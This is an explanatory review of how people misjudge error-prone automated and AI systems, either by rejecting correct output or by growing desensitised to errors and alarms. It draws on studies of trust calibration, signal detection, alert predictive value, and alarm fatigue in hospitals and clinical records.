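# How repeated AI errors lead users to reject good output or ignore bad output

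## Two opposite ways of misjudging a system that makes mistakes

People who work with an automated system that makes mistakes have to decide, case by case, whether to act on its output, and they can go wrong in two opposite ways. One is over-rejection, in which people reject correct output or stop using the system for work it would do well. The other is desensitisation, in which people react less to the system's errors or warnings as they meet more of them, until they hardly notice them. Researchers studied both problems in aviation, shipping and factory control long before the present generation of AI, and they now find them among doctors, nurses and programmers who use AI tools.

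Players in a trivia tournament misjudged AI teammates in both ways within a few hours. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) put 23 experienced quiz players into teams, and each team drafted AI teammates from a shared pool of sixteen. On some questions an AI teammate could buzz in and answer by itself, and a wrong answer shut the whole team out of the question. One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. An AI buzzed with 90% confidence and answered "Willy Wonka". The correct answer was Christ, and the AI's human teammates immediately asked to mute it for the rest of the game. On other questions the players gave their own answer, saw what two AIs suggested, and could then change their answer. In this format, one strong team tended to keep its wrong answers when an AI had offered the right one, while a weaker team tended to give up right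 answers for an AI's wrong ones.

Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active, so the muting was mostly justified. Only one team, a strong one, muted too much. But compared with a policy that had perfect foresight, 73% of muting decisions came too late, and 18% came too early, by about ten questions out of twenty.

The AIs in the pool ranged from 30% to 80% accuracy, so some of the difference between teams may come from the AIs they picked. General practitioners in the UK come closer to sharing one assistant. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 141 who use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Of these doctors, 86% used the same product, 41% said they correct nearly all of their notes, and 16% said they correct a tenth or fewer. A low correction rate could mean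 that a doctor has simple consultations and good drafts, or that the doctor has stopped reading the drafts closely.

### The four outcomes

Any decision to accept or reject AI output ends in one of four ways: the user accepts right output, accepts wrong output, rejects right output or rejects wrong output. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, counted all four in an experiment in which 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI's advice was right exactly 75% of the time. These are the results for the 60 people who saw only the AI's overall verdict, as shares of all their decisions:

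| | AI right (75%) | AI wrong (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| **User accepts** | 50.8% | 14.1% |
| **User rejects** | 24.2% | 10.9% |

Over-rejection belongs in the bottom left cell and, with advice of this kind, desensitisation belongs in the top right. But a count in either cell isn't enough to diagnose the problem. Anyone who can't tell right output from wrong with certainty will reject some right output, and this becomes over-rejection only when it happens more often than the error rate and the consequences of mistakes justify. Desensitisation is a change over time, so a user who misses as many errors on the first day as on the hundredth has some other problem, probably that the errors are hard to spot.

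The people in the table rejected about a third of the right advice and accepted more than half of the wrong advice. Their final answers were correct 61.8% of the time, but would have been correct 75% of the time if they had accepted all the advice. Other participants saw separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation for each. They were correct 66.9% of the time, but only because they agreed with the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

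A user who rejects everything catches every error, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of whether people catch AI errors must also measure whether they accept correct output. The research literature usually calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

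*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a stricter count that also includes the user's own first answer. Someone who already thinks a car is overpriced, and then hears the same from the AI, has not relied on it. So this version covers only cases where one of them is right and the other wrong, and records whether the user switched to the AI's answer. This measures the AI's influence more cleanly, but it requires recording the user's answer before the AI's appears. The tournament did this, though it would be a nuisance in many workplaces.

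### Fit, costs and the amount of trust

In this literature, trust is a belief about how well a system will perform, and reliance is acting on its output, whatever the user believes about it. Users often have one without the other. A tired doctor, for example, may sign off an AI draft without trusting it much. In interviews for *Offloading Score* (2026), two people who made little use of an AI tool said they hadn't known what it could do and would have used it more if they had. From a usage log alone, it would have looked as if they had rejected the tool.

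Calibration is how closely a user's trust or reliance matches how often the system is right in the cases at hand. High trust in a system that is nearly always right is well calibrated, and so is low trust in a poor one. Identifying over-rejection or desensitisation therefore requires knowing how accurate the system is, as well as how much the user trusts it.

Costs matter as much as accuracy. Suppose that accepting a wrong output costs *A* and rejecting a right one costs *R*, and let *p* be the probability that the output is wrong. Rejecting is the cheaper choice when *pA* > (1 − *p*)*R*, which is to say when

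*p* > *R* / (*A* + *R*).

If accepting a wrong output does as much harm as rejecting a right one, a user should reject an output only when it is more than 50% likely to be wrong. A user with no other clue should therefore accept the output of a system that is right 75% of the time, and rejecting all of it would be over-rejection. If accepting a wrong output does nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the threshold falls to 10%, and the same user should reject everything from that system, or at least check it first.

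*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that for community health workers, acting on a wrong answer is more harmful than rejecting a correct one. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, but if she acts on a wrong answer she may give the wrong dose. The argument seems right when those alternatives are good. But rejecting correct output may well be the more harmful mistake when her training doesn't cover the case or when the output is a warning that a patient is getting worse.

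### Alarm, adviser, agent

"Ignoring errors" means something different depending on the job the AI does.

An alarm can fail by warning when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or by staying silent when something is (a miss). False alarms are the typical error, largely because of the base rate, the share of all cases in which the problem is present. When problems are rare, even a good detector can send mostly false warnings. Ignoring a false alarm is not a mistake, but the habit does harm when the user starts ignoring true alarms too. Desensitisation then has the same result as over-rejection, because the user rejects correct output. An over-rejecting user notices the alarm and discounts it, while a desensitised user no longer notices it. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of patient monitoring, covers 48 studies that looked at alerts, 30 of which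 reported mainly negative effects. In some hospitals, staff ignored the alarms or switched them off.

When an AI system acts as an adviser, its typical error is a wrong answer that looks much like a right one. Users can misjudge it by accepting its wrong answers or by abandoning it after seeing it fail. Researchers call the second mistake algorithm aversion when the alternative is a human judge who does worse. Some loss of interest after errors is sensible, because a tool that fails more often is worth less. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people who had seen an AI tool make one error bid $0.27 on average to use it, while those who had seen five bid $0.21. The lower bids do not by themselves show that anyone judged the tool too harshly.

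**An agent** carries out a task itself and stops to ask for permission or review. Its typical error is a harmful action among many harmless ones. Because approval is nearly always the right response, it is easy to approve without looking, and habituation can weaken the user's response to each new request. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Those actions can matter more than the code, because a command can delete data, or reading a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the finished program.

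A long run of approvals is hard to interpret, too. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed another 115, and concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and should not be treated as a stable preference. Over-rejection is harder to see, because much of it consists of work that people never give the agent. Wu and colleagues found that the freedom developers gave their agents varied much more between developers than between activities. If developers were matching that freedom to what agents do well, one might expect it to vary more by activity, though differences in the developers' agents and projects could also explain the pattern.

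### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

The standard vocabulary comes from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997), which distinguishes use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the effects on the people left in it, which can lead to both misuse and disuse. Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause of disuse. They argued that many false alarms occur because designers weigh them against misses when setting the alarm's threshold, but don't consider the base rate of the condition it detects. A worker who ignores an alarm may therefore be reacting to a design mistake. Over-rejection is a form of disuse, but desensitisation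 fits the scheme less neatly, because the same gradual loss of attention produces disuse of an alarm and misuse of an adviser or an agent.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argued that trust should match what the automation can do. They called trust above that level overtrust, which leads to misuse. Their example was the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They called trust below that level distrust, which leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Even if trust is right on average, it also needs resolution, meaning that it rises and falls with capability, and specificity, meaning that it attaches to particular functions and moments rather than to the whole system. A GP shows both by trusting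 an AI scribe with a simple consultation but checking it closely when three people are talking.

Lee and See also reported a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people with a strong general tendency to trust automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while people with a weak tendency caught 18.7%. This suggests that trusting people are not necessarily careless. Experience does not reliably improve trust calibration either. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues had 418 people in the UK judge an AI's assessments of skin lesions, and the participants' trust was no better calibrated after fifteen cases than at the start.

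### What a deployer has to work out

Four questions follow for anyone who deploys such a system, and each depends on the answer to the one before.

1. **How often will users meet errors?** This depends on the error rate, the base rate and the number of cases each person sees. An agent that asks permission 50 times a day, and proposes something harmful once in 500 requests, will put one harmful request in front of each user about every ten working days, along with 499 harmless ones.

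2. **How will they react?** Probably not all in the same way. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* sorted 239 nurses at one Romanian hospital by their own reports: 26.8% tended to over-trust AI alerts, 32.2% resisted them, and the remaining 41.0% were somewhere between. Reactions can also be out of proportion to the errors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes studies in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw errors, although the system was performing within the expected range.

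3. **How can the deployer measure the reaction?** The acceptance rate won't do. If a system is right 95% of the time and a reviewer accepts 95% of its output, the reviewer may be catching every error, or may be rejecting one item in twenty at random and letting nearly all the errors through. Someone has to find out, for at least a sample of cases, which outputs were right.

4. **What should change?** This comes last because a remedy for one failure can feed the other. Encouraging people to accept more output helps those who reject too much of it and harms those who have stopped checking. Raising an alarm's threshold gives staff fewer false alarms, at the price of more misses.

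## Estimating how often alerts will be false and how people will respond

A detector usually gives each case a score and warns when the score passes a threshold. Cases with a real problem tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, so no threshold separates them completely. Lowering the threshold raises the hit rate but also the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that set off a warning.

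Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, gave student pilots an alert for aircraft on a collision course. With a fairly high threshold, the alert caught 36 of 46 conflicts and gave 10 false warnings in 34 harmless encounters. With a lower threshold, it caught 42 of the 46 conflicts but gave 16 false warnings.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of this trade-off, describes a detector with two numbers. Sensitivity (*d′*) measures how far apart the scores of the two groups lie, and the criterion (*c*) gives the position of the threshold. Both come from the hit rate *h* and the false-alarm rate *f*, once each has been converted to a z-score (the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the curve below it):

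*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)  and  *c* = −½[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)]

The pilots' alert was hardly any better at telling conflicts from harmless encounters at the lower threshold, where its *d′* was about 1.4, than at the higher one, where it was about 1.3. A deployer can often change *c* with a setting, but raising *d′* takes better data or a better model.

### From error rates to predictive value

Users don't see the hit rate or the false-alarm rate. They see warnings, and they learn roughly how many of them are true. That share is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends on the base rate *b* as well as on the detector:

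PPV = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Suppose an AI system screens 10,000 cases, of which 100 (1%) have a real problem and 9,900 are harmless. The table compares two alert thresholds.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| True alerts | 90 | 80 |
| False alerts | 495 | 99 |
| Problems the system misses | 10 | 20 |
| PPV | 15% | 45% |
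| Real problems acted on, if people respond in proportion to PPV | 14 | 36 |

When only 1% of cases are real problems, a false-alarm rate of 5% makes most alerts false, because there are 99 harmless cases for every real problem. At that base rate, true alerts outnumber false ones only if the hit rate is more than 99 times the false-alarm rate. Parasuraman and Riley thought designers were neglecting this arithmetic.

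The bottom row shows that people act on more real problems under the stricter setting, even though it detects ten fewer. If people act on only 15% of the looser setting's alerts, they act on about 14 of the 90 true ones, compared with about 36 of 80 under the stricter setting, where they act on 45%. The example slightly overstates the stricter setting's advantage. If the scores were normally distributed and *d′* stayed the same, cutting false alarms to 1% would lower the hit rate to about 73%, and people would act on about 31 real problems, still more than twice as many as under the looser setting.

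A deployer has to use the base rate of the place where the system will run. If a vendor tested the looser setting on a set of cases where half had the problem, the PPV would be 95%. Modest errors in estimating the base rate also change the PPV considerably. If the true rate is 0.5%, the PPV falls to 8%, and if it is 2%, the PPV rises to 27%.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, used this dependence to create five very different alarms from one simulated detector. They kept its hit rate at 80% and its false-alarm rate at 40%, and changed only the base rate. The last column gives the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silences that are correct.

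| Base rate | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 98% |
| 18% | 30% | 93% |
| 33% | 50% | 86% |
| 54% | 70% | 72% |
| 81% | 90% | 41% |

When problems are rare, this detector's alarms are very unreliable, but it is nearly always right when it gives no alarm. When problems are common, its alarms are nearly always right, but the lack of an alarm is very unreliable evidence that nothing is wrong.

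### Do people respond in proportion?

The figures of 14 and 36 rest on an assumption about behaviour that psychologists have tested in the laboratory. The earliest systematic work is on the cry-wolf effect, the fall in response that follows false alarms. In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) describes experiments in which people were threatened with an electric shock. Warnings came in three stages, and people had three minutes to protect themselves. He varied the pace of the warnings and the probability of the threat, and studied both fear and protective behaviour. He reports that most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. The later stages can therefore have prompted few others to act.

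A working day with dozens of alarms differs from waiting for a shock. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) came closer to working conditions in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. They gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, which is called probability matching. The other 10% answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none. Bliss (1993) reported in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, his dissertation on the same work, that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed response rates, but only modestly.

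This supports the assumption, though it also makes the students look rather irrational. Suppose a share *p* of alarms is true and a person answers a share *p* of them, without being able to tell which are true. That person is right *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of the time. If 25% of alarms are true, that is 62.5% of the time, while someone who ignored every alarm would be right 75% of the time. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best policy is to answer every alarm when *p* is above 50% and none when it is below.

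Manzey and colleagues found many more people who behaved this way. In their simulated chemical plant, 56 students did mental arithmetic while containers went through a quality check. A red light signalled a faulty container, which the student could send for rework or let through. Students gained two points for each right decision and lost two for each wrong one. The researchers let them practise with feedback, told them exactly how often the alarm was right, and then ran two blocks of 100 containers.

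On average, the response rate again rose with the PPV. In the second block, students answered about 16% of alarms when the PPV was 10%, and almost all of them when it was 70% or 90%. But individual students varied widely. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. Those who answered only some tended to respond at a rate higher than the PPV. With a PPV of 50%, for example, they answered 66% of alarms.

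Proportional response is a fair first guess for a deployer to make about a large group whose members can't check alerts, but it predicts any one person's behavior poorly. If half the staff ignore nearly all alerts and the rest respond to most of them, the department's average response rate may look reasonable while the number of problems caught depends on who is on shift.

The laboratory figures also come from short sessions with frequent alarms. The lowest base rate that Manzey and colleagues used was 5%. Answering an alarm took little more than a click, so people who have to walk down a corridor to respond may well answer fewer. Results from repeated alarms also don't apply to a single false alarm. Mackie (2023) writes in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing on public warnings, that people who understand why one false alarm happened usually respond just as readily to the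 next warning, but that people become less likely to act over time when a hazard produces many false alarms.

### When people can check

Users respond differently when they can check whether an alert is true before acting on it. Manzey and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 new students, who could open a display that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do the arithmetic.

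The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of the alarms were false (a PPV of 10%), students checked most of them, and nobody in the groups with a PPV of 10% or 30% ignored more than nine alarms in ten. Students' decisions were most accurate when the PPV was lowest. They judged 98% of the alarms correctly when the PPV was 10%, but only 82% when it was 70%, because they trusted the more reliable alarm enough to skip some of the checks. Checking reduced their output on the other task. With a PPV of 50% or less, they completed about 61 arithmetic orders per block, compared with 75 in the experiment without checks.

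Making the check slower had little effect. When it took about 14 seconds, another 60 students checked slightly less often, and only three of them ignored more than 80% of the alarms. Adding a third task had more effect. Among a further 60 students who had this extra work, those with a PPV of 10% again ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 in that group ignored over 90%. At a PPV of 30%, checking was still the most common response.

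In the screening example, this could reverse the choice of threshold. If staff can check alerts quickly and have time to, they might find nearly all of the 90 problems that the looser setting flags, compared with 80 for the stricter one. The estimate of 14 applies to people who can't check or are too busy to. It is uncertain how widely this finding applies, because the students' display was never wrong, whereas a nurse who checks a patient or an analyst who investigates a security alert is often still unsure afterward.

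### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

An alarm also affects what people do while it is silent. The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting on a warning, from reliance, which is taking the absence of a warning to mean that all is well. (The alarm literature uses "reliance" in this narrow sense, so "reliance on silence" is clearer.) In theory the two should be independent, because compliance should depend on the PPV, which false alarms lower, and reliance on silence on the NPV, which misses lower. For example, a smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast may still detect every fire, so people could still rely on its silence.

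Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that people's compliance and reliance are not entirely separate. They had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Half of the 80 trials contained a system failure. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect.

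As the theory predicts, students whose alarm missed failures watched the gauge more and followed the target less well, but they responded to the alarm in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm. False alarms hurt performance more. Students who had them took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, longer than the 0.91 seconds that students with no alarm took to notice the same failures. They also followed the target badly while the alarm was silent, with a tracking error of 243, compared with between about 100 and 130 for the groups with a perfect alarm or none. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they had no reason to watch the gauge during these silences, but they seem to have watched it anyway.

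These students responded more slowly, but they were probably checking the alarms rather than ignoring them. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms and accepted only 35% of the false ones. Even so, they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than the students who had no alarm.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, objected that each faulty alarm in this kind of study made only one type of error, so either its PPV or its NPV was 100%. People might treat a signal that is never wrong as a special case, which could explain the lopsided result. They therefore tested 60 students with cues that could be wrong in both directions. The students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, with a red or green cue to help them, and learned after every image whether they had been right.

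The asymmetry remained. Changing the NPV from 75% to 95% made no measurable difference to how far students followed red cues. But when the PPV was 75%, students gave no weight to green cues, even though 90% of the green cues were correct. When the PPV was 95%, they relied on them. Each group had only 15 people, so the lack of an effect on compliance is weaker evidence than the effect on reliance. The experiment counts against one popular explanation, that false alarms do more damage because people notice them more than misses, since both kinds of cue were visible and every error was revealed. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing something, so any doubt about the system makes them stop trusting it when it indicates that nothing is wrong.

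Two other results suggest the opposite. In Manzey and colleagues' chemical plant experiment, students in the groups with the highest NPVs relied on green lights almost completely, although up to 90% of their alarms were false. In the cockpit experiments, Wickens and Colcombe found that pilots with the lower alert threshold complied less with alerts but flew better, which suggests that they trusted the absence of an alert more.

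Differences in study design may explain much of the disagreement. Lowering the alarm threshold in the cockpit study produced more false alarms but fewer misses, so silence became better evidence of safety, and its NPV rose from about 71% to 82%. In the chemical plant study, the groups with the most false alarms also had the most trustworthy green lights. Dixon and colleagues added false alarms without making silence any more informative, and so did Wiczorek and colleagues when they lowered the PPV. False alarms therefore probably weaken reliance on silence, but when they come from a lower threshold, the drop in misses can outweigh that effect.

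In the screening example, at least 99.8% of unflagged cases are correctly left unflagged at either setting, so staff would gain very little from searching them. If the looser setting's low PPV leads staff to search them anyway, the lost time is another harm caused by its false alarms.

### When ignoring an alert is reasonable

Whether someone should check an alert depends on the cost of checking and on what the check might prevent. Let *k* be the cost of a check and *H* the harm that the check avoids when the alert is true. The user pays *k* every time but avoids *H* only in the share of cases given by the PPV. Checking is worthwhile on average only if PPV × *H* is greater than *k*, which is to say if

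PPV > *k* / *H*.

The rule assumes that a check always shows whether there is a problem and that nobody would otherwise have found the problem in time. *H* should be smaller if checks are unreliable or someone else is likely to catch the problem in time.

At the looser setting, which has a PPV of 15%, checking an alert is worthwhile if the harm avoided by catching a real problem is more than about 6.5 times the burden of checking. At the stricter setting, the ratio is about 2.2. If a check takes five minutes, the harm avoided must therefore be equivalent to more than about 33 minutes of work at the looser setting, or 11 minutes at the stricter one.

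- If an overlooked problem costs an hour of extra work, *k*/*H* is 8%. Staff should check every alert under either setting, and ignoring alerts is a mistake.
- If it costs 20 minutes, *k*/*H* is 25%. Ignoring the looser system's alerts is sensible, but ignoring the stricter system's alerts is a mistake.
- If it costs ten minutes, *k*/*H* is 50%, and staff can reasonably ignore both.

When an overlooked problem could kill someone, *k*/*H* is tiny, so every alert may be worth checking even if nearly all of them are false. A low PPV alone therefore can't justify ignoring alerts. The rule also implies that responding in proportion to the PPV is never the best policy for alerts that look alike, because if one is worth checking, all of them are, unless time runs out.

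Checking can also be wasteful when nearly all alerts are true (a very high PPV). If *F* is the loss from a needless response and *k* is the loss from checking, acting at once is better on average when (1 − PPV) × *F* is less than *k*. The students in Manzey and colleagues' study roughly fit this pattern, most often acting without checking when 90% of alarms were true.

The researchers thought that their students checked too much when the PPV was low, which can be tested using their scoring system. Students gained two points for catching a faulty container and lost two for letting it through, so each catch made a difference of four points. With a PPV of 10%, each block contained about four true alarms, so checking could gain at most 16 points over ignoring every alarm. The students gave up about 14 arithmetic orders, worth 21 points, so they were checking slightly too much. With a PPV of 30%,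 there were about 14 true alarms, worth some 58 points, and checking gained much more than it lost. The comparison is rough, since it involves two different groups of students and uses an average for the lost orders, but it suggests that students checked too much only at the bottom of the PPV range.

People don't necessarily weigh errors the way an employer or experimenter intends. In Wiczorek and Meyer's *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, 72 students earned ten points for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, and could give up two points for a second look at an image. Some were told they were screening for cancer, others that they were sorting two types of tissue. The points were identical, but students whose system was prone to false alarms took second looks much more often when they thought they were screening for cancer. The description made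 no such difference with the other two systems, and Wiczorek and Meyer advise caution about the overall pattern. Still, a deployer who estimates *H* should ask what the staff believe is at stake.

Staff may also not have time to check every alert. If they do check everything, the looser setting finds ten more problems than the stricter one but requires 406 more checks, so it is better only if finding a problem is worth more than about 41 checks. At five minutes per check, the looser setting's 585 alerts take 49 hours, and the stricter setting's 179 take 15. A team with 20 hours to spare could check every alert from the stricter setting and find all 80 of the problems it flags. With the looser setting, the same team could check only 240 alerts, and would find about 37 problems if it couldn't tell which alerts were more likely to be true.

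## Recognising alarm fatigue in hospitals and other workplaces

Hospital monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing, blood pressure or blood oxygen crosses a set limit, or when software detects an abnormal heart rhythm. Most of these alarms need no action, and nurses rarely have time to check them all. Staff who have heard a great many such alarms respond late or not at all, which is usually called alarm fatigue. The term describes this behaviour but does not explain it, and at least three different causes could produce it.

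### How many alarms need no action

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm for 31 days in five adult intensive care units with a total of 77 beds. They counted 2,558,760 alarms, about 85% of which were silent messages on a screen. The audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, so a nurse with two patients would hear about 187 from those patients' monitors in a 12-hour shift.

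Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even true alarms often needed no response. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

For this reason, many researchers count actionable alarms instead of true ones. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) defines an actionable alarm as a true alarm that led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. The share of alarms that are actionable matters more to a nurse deciding whether to respond than the share that are technically true.

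That share varies a great deal. Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, collected these figures from the original studies:

| Setting | Actionable share of alarms |
|---|---|
| Adult intensive care | under 1% to 26% |
| Adult wards | 20% to 36% |
| Children's intensive care | 3% to 13% |
| Children's ward (one study) | 1% |
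| Recovery room after surgery (one study) | 17% |

Only four of the 24 observational studies in the review met its criteria for a lower risk of bias, and all but one took place in a single hospital. A deployer would do better to sample local alarms than to use a number from this table.

The best-known figure, that 85% to 99% of alarms need no intervention, is less well supported than any of these. It appears in *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), an alert from the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals. The alert describes the figure as an estimate and cites a trade association's magazine. The adult wards in the table fall below that range, at 64% to 80%.

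Figures also become less accurate as reviews repeat them. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (Shah and Senapati, 2026) credits Bonafide with finding that 10–20% of alarms need intervention. In Bonafide's 2015 study, the share was 12.9% in intensive care but 1.0% on the ward, which is below that range.

### The recorded harm

Shah and Senapati also repeat a count of 566 alarm-related deaths in the United States between 2005 and 2010. The number comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, but the dates seem to be wrong. The FDA's text, reprinted in HCPLive's *Growing alarm over alarm fatigue in hospitals*, gives 566 reports of deaths from 2005 through 2008. The Joint Commission's alert gave the same number for January 2005 to June 2010. The Massachusetts Nurses Association cites a different count for that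 longer period, of 216 reports that manufacturers filed with the FDA about monitor-related deaths. Someone probably combined the total from the first count with the dates from the second.

Neither count measures deaths from alarm fatigue. The FDA noted that in many of its reports, users didn't know how the monitor worked or hadn't checked whether its alarms were on. Pennsylvania's records allow a rough estimate of how many alarm-related deaths involved alarm fatigue. For *Physiologic Alarm Management*, Lacker (2011) searched the state's database by keyword for deaths related to alarm monitoring from June 2004 to December 2010 and found 187 reports to examine. According to the Massachusetts Nurses Association, 35 deaths in the Pennsylvania data were related to monitor alarms, and nine of those involved alarm fatigue.

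The Joint Commission's database held 98 alarm-related events from January 2009 to June 2012, including 80 deaths. In its alert, the Commission names alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor but gives counts only for other factors, such as alarms wrongly turned off (36) and absent or inadequate alarm systems (30). The categories overlap, since staff with alarm fatigue may be the ones who turn alarms off. The Commission also warns that reporting is mostly voluntary, so the figures can't show how common such events are.

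Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a fatal cardiac arrest. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing the alarms, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

### Three explanations that make different predictions

Staff might miss alarms because they have too much to deal with, because they no longer notice a repeated sound, or because they have learned that the alarm is seldom worth answering, and each explanation leads to different predictions.

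| Explanation | When responses should fall | What should restore them |
|---|---|---|
| Overload (too much work per alert) | When many alerts arrive together, or cases are complex | A lighter load, almost at once |
| Desensitisation (a weakening response to the same repeated alert) | With each exposure, even if the workload and the share of true alerts stay constant | A break, or an alert that looks or sounds new |
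| Reasoned judgement (the alert is usually not worth acting on) | When few alerts are true or a miss would do little harm | More accurate alerts, or other evidence that this one is true |

The most useful test for alarm fatigue is how people respond to true alarms. Someone who is overloaded or desensitised should miss true alarms along with false ones, while someone exercising judgement should still answer the true ones if they can tell them apart, for example by the type of alarm or the patient's condition. Without such a clue, a person who reasons well may ignore every alert, as many of the students in the chemical plant experiment did.

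### What health records show

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested whether overload or desensitisation better explained alert fatigue, using records from a network of health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of reminders, while acceptance of drug alerts was below 1%.

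If overload were the problem, clinicians should accept fewer alerts when they had more visits, sicker patients, more alerts per visit, or more repeats of an alert for the same patient in the same year. The researchers couldn't review more than a million alerts by hand, so they counted repeats, which were unlikely to contain anything new. The table shows how acceptance changed with each factor when the others were held constant. "Unclear" means the result could easily be chance.

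| Factor | Reminders | Drug alerts |
|---|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower | 49% higher |
| One more drug alert per visit | 91% higher | unclear |
| Repeats up by five percentage points | 10% lower | unclear (16% lower) |
| 100 more visits a year | no effect | no effect |
| Sicker patients | unclear (lower) | unclear (lower) |
| Nurse practitioner, not physician | unclear | 4.6 times as high |

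Clinicians who received more reminders per visit than the median accepted 15.8% of them, compared with 26.7% for the rest, which fits overload well. The number of visits per year made no difference, but it is a crude measure of pressure because a part-time clinician can be just as rushed during each visit.

Two results go the other way. Clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, and those who got more reminders accepted more drug alerts. Ancker and colleagues suggest that an unmeasured factor, such as patients taking many medicines, may explain the first result. The results on drug-alert acceptance are weak evidence because acceptance was so close to zero that it could hardly fall further.

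The effect of repeated alerts, which Ancker and colleagues count as evidence for overload, fits reasoned judgement at least as well. When a clinician had overridden a reminder once, the chance of overriding a later repeat for the same patient was 87.9%, compared with 51.9% when the clinician had accepted it the first time. For drug alerts the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. Clinicians seem to be sticking to decisions they have already made about a patient, which is often sensible. A doctor who has deliberately prescribed two interacting drugs and is monitoring the patient doesn't need to reconsider at every renewal.

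To test for desensitisation, the researchers looked at newly introduced reminders. If clinicians were becoming desensitised, they would accept a new reminder most often at first and less often as the novelty wore off. Six reminders had enough data, covering 46 clinicians. Only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, showed an early peak in acceptance and then a drop, probably because patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

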